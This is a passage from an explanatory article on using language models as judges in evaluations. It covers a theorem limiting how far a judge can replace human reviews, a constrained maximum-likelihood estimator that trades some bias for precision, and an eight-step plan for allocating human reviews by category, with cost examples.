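The theorem does not apply to a judge whose agreement rate exceeds the model's score, but such a judge may still save very few human reviews. The table shows the general limit for several cases. The figures for the close models on MT-Bench and for the judge with an answer key are based on an assumed true score of 50% and equal rates of both kinds of error.

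| Case | Agreement rate | Model's score | Most that one review can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writing judge | 90% | 60% | 2.7 |
| The writing judge on a stronger model | 90% | 95% | 1.3 |
| The mathematics judge | 81% | 60% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 on close models in MT-Bench | 70% | 50% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini on customer-service agents | 56% | 53% | 1.02 |
| Judges with an answer key | 96.5% | 50% | 7.4 |

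Only the writing judge on the stronger model meets the theorem's last condition. The mathematics judge and GPT-4.1 mini do not meet it, but they still do not double the value of a human review.

The last row uses the average accuracy of the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on exam questions. These judges easily avoid the limit because they had the answer key. Someone had to write that key first, so the judges save work only on grading.

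Current judges are most likely to avoid the theorem's limit when they have something the evaluated model didn't, such as a reference answer, a specific rubric or the results of running the code. They can also avoid it when the evaluated model is weak. Using a more capable judge doesn't guarantee this, because the models it grades are improving too. If the best models score 95% on a category, even a judge with 94% agreement meets the theorem's condition.

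Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on real data, using MMLU. Their judges answered each question themselves and then checked whether the evaluated model gave the same answer. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Among the 57 individual subjects, it exceeded two in only six when Claude judged GPT-4 and in only one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4. These models are from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern should hold whenever judging an answer requires solving the question.

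### Accepting a little bias for more precision

The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, so a method that accepts some bias can sometimes have a smaller total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood. This method finds the combination of model accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the human and judge verdicts together, while keeping the judge's error rates within ranges estimated from the human reviews.

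For example, if the judge caught 12 of the 20 wrong answers that people found, the method would allow a specificity between about 47% and 71%. This prevents a small sample from producing an implausible estimate. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so the true rate will fairly often fall outside the range. More human reviews narrow the ranges, which limits the resulting error.

On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered and similar estimates, which is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more human reviews. A version that first grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding roughly 40% more reviews. The gains were largest when human reviews were scarce.

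Wrong constraints can cause a lasting bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if a tester fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the random error but not the bias. Borrowing the rates from another category could easily cause this problem. The method makes most sense for a category with a few dozen fresh reviews, and the weighted prediction-powered estimate is simpler when there are several hundred.

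### Planning human review by category

A tester can plan the reviews for each category in the following steps.

1. **Set the target.** Decide whose verdict should count as correct, since every correction moves the judge's score towards the human reviewers' standard, including their mistakes. Then choose a margin of error. Near a score of 50%, n* is about 200 for 7 points and about 385 for 5 points.
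2. **Count the items.** The formula needs judge ratings of different items, and grading the same answers again doesn't count. A category with 100 items can't match the precision of 200 independent reviews, however good the judge is.
3. **Run a pilot.** Have people grade about 50 random answers per category for each model, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Use these grades to estimate sensitivity, specificity and R².
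4. **Plan for a worse judge than the pilot suggests.** With 50 reviews, an estimated R² of 0.7 could plausibly mean anything from about 0.53 to 0.82. At 0.53, matching 200 reviews with 2,000 judge ratings takes about 100 reviews instead of 65.
5. **Allocate the reviews.** Use Kim's formula separately for each category. If R² is around 0.1 or lower, it is simpler to report the human score and leave the judge out.
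6. **Choose the answers at random.** The pilot reviews can count towards the total if they were random too. If people review some kinds of answers more often, such as those the judge was unsure about, record the probabilities and weight the results accordingly.
7. **Calculate the score and its interval.** Use the weighted prediction-powered estimate, and publish the raw score and the judge's error rates with it. To compare two models, have people review both models' answers to the same items, and calculate the interval for the difference directly.
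8. **Review new models separately.** Draw a fresh sample for each new model. Reuse an old calibration only if the judge's error rates have stayed stable across several similar models in that category, and even then not to separate close ones.

Suppose four categories have the R² values in the table above and 2,000 answers each. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews per category without a judge takes 44, 79, 131 and 182 reviews, a total of 436 instead of 800. At $25 per review, that is $10,900 instead of $20,000 for each model. Dividing the 436 reviews equally would cost the same, but the margin of error would be under 5 points in the category with the highest R² and about 9 points in the one with the lowest.
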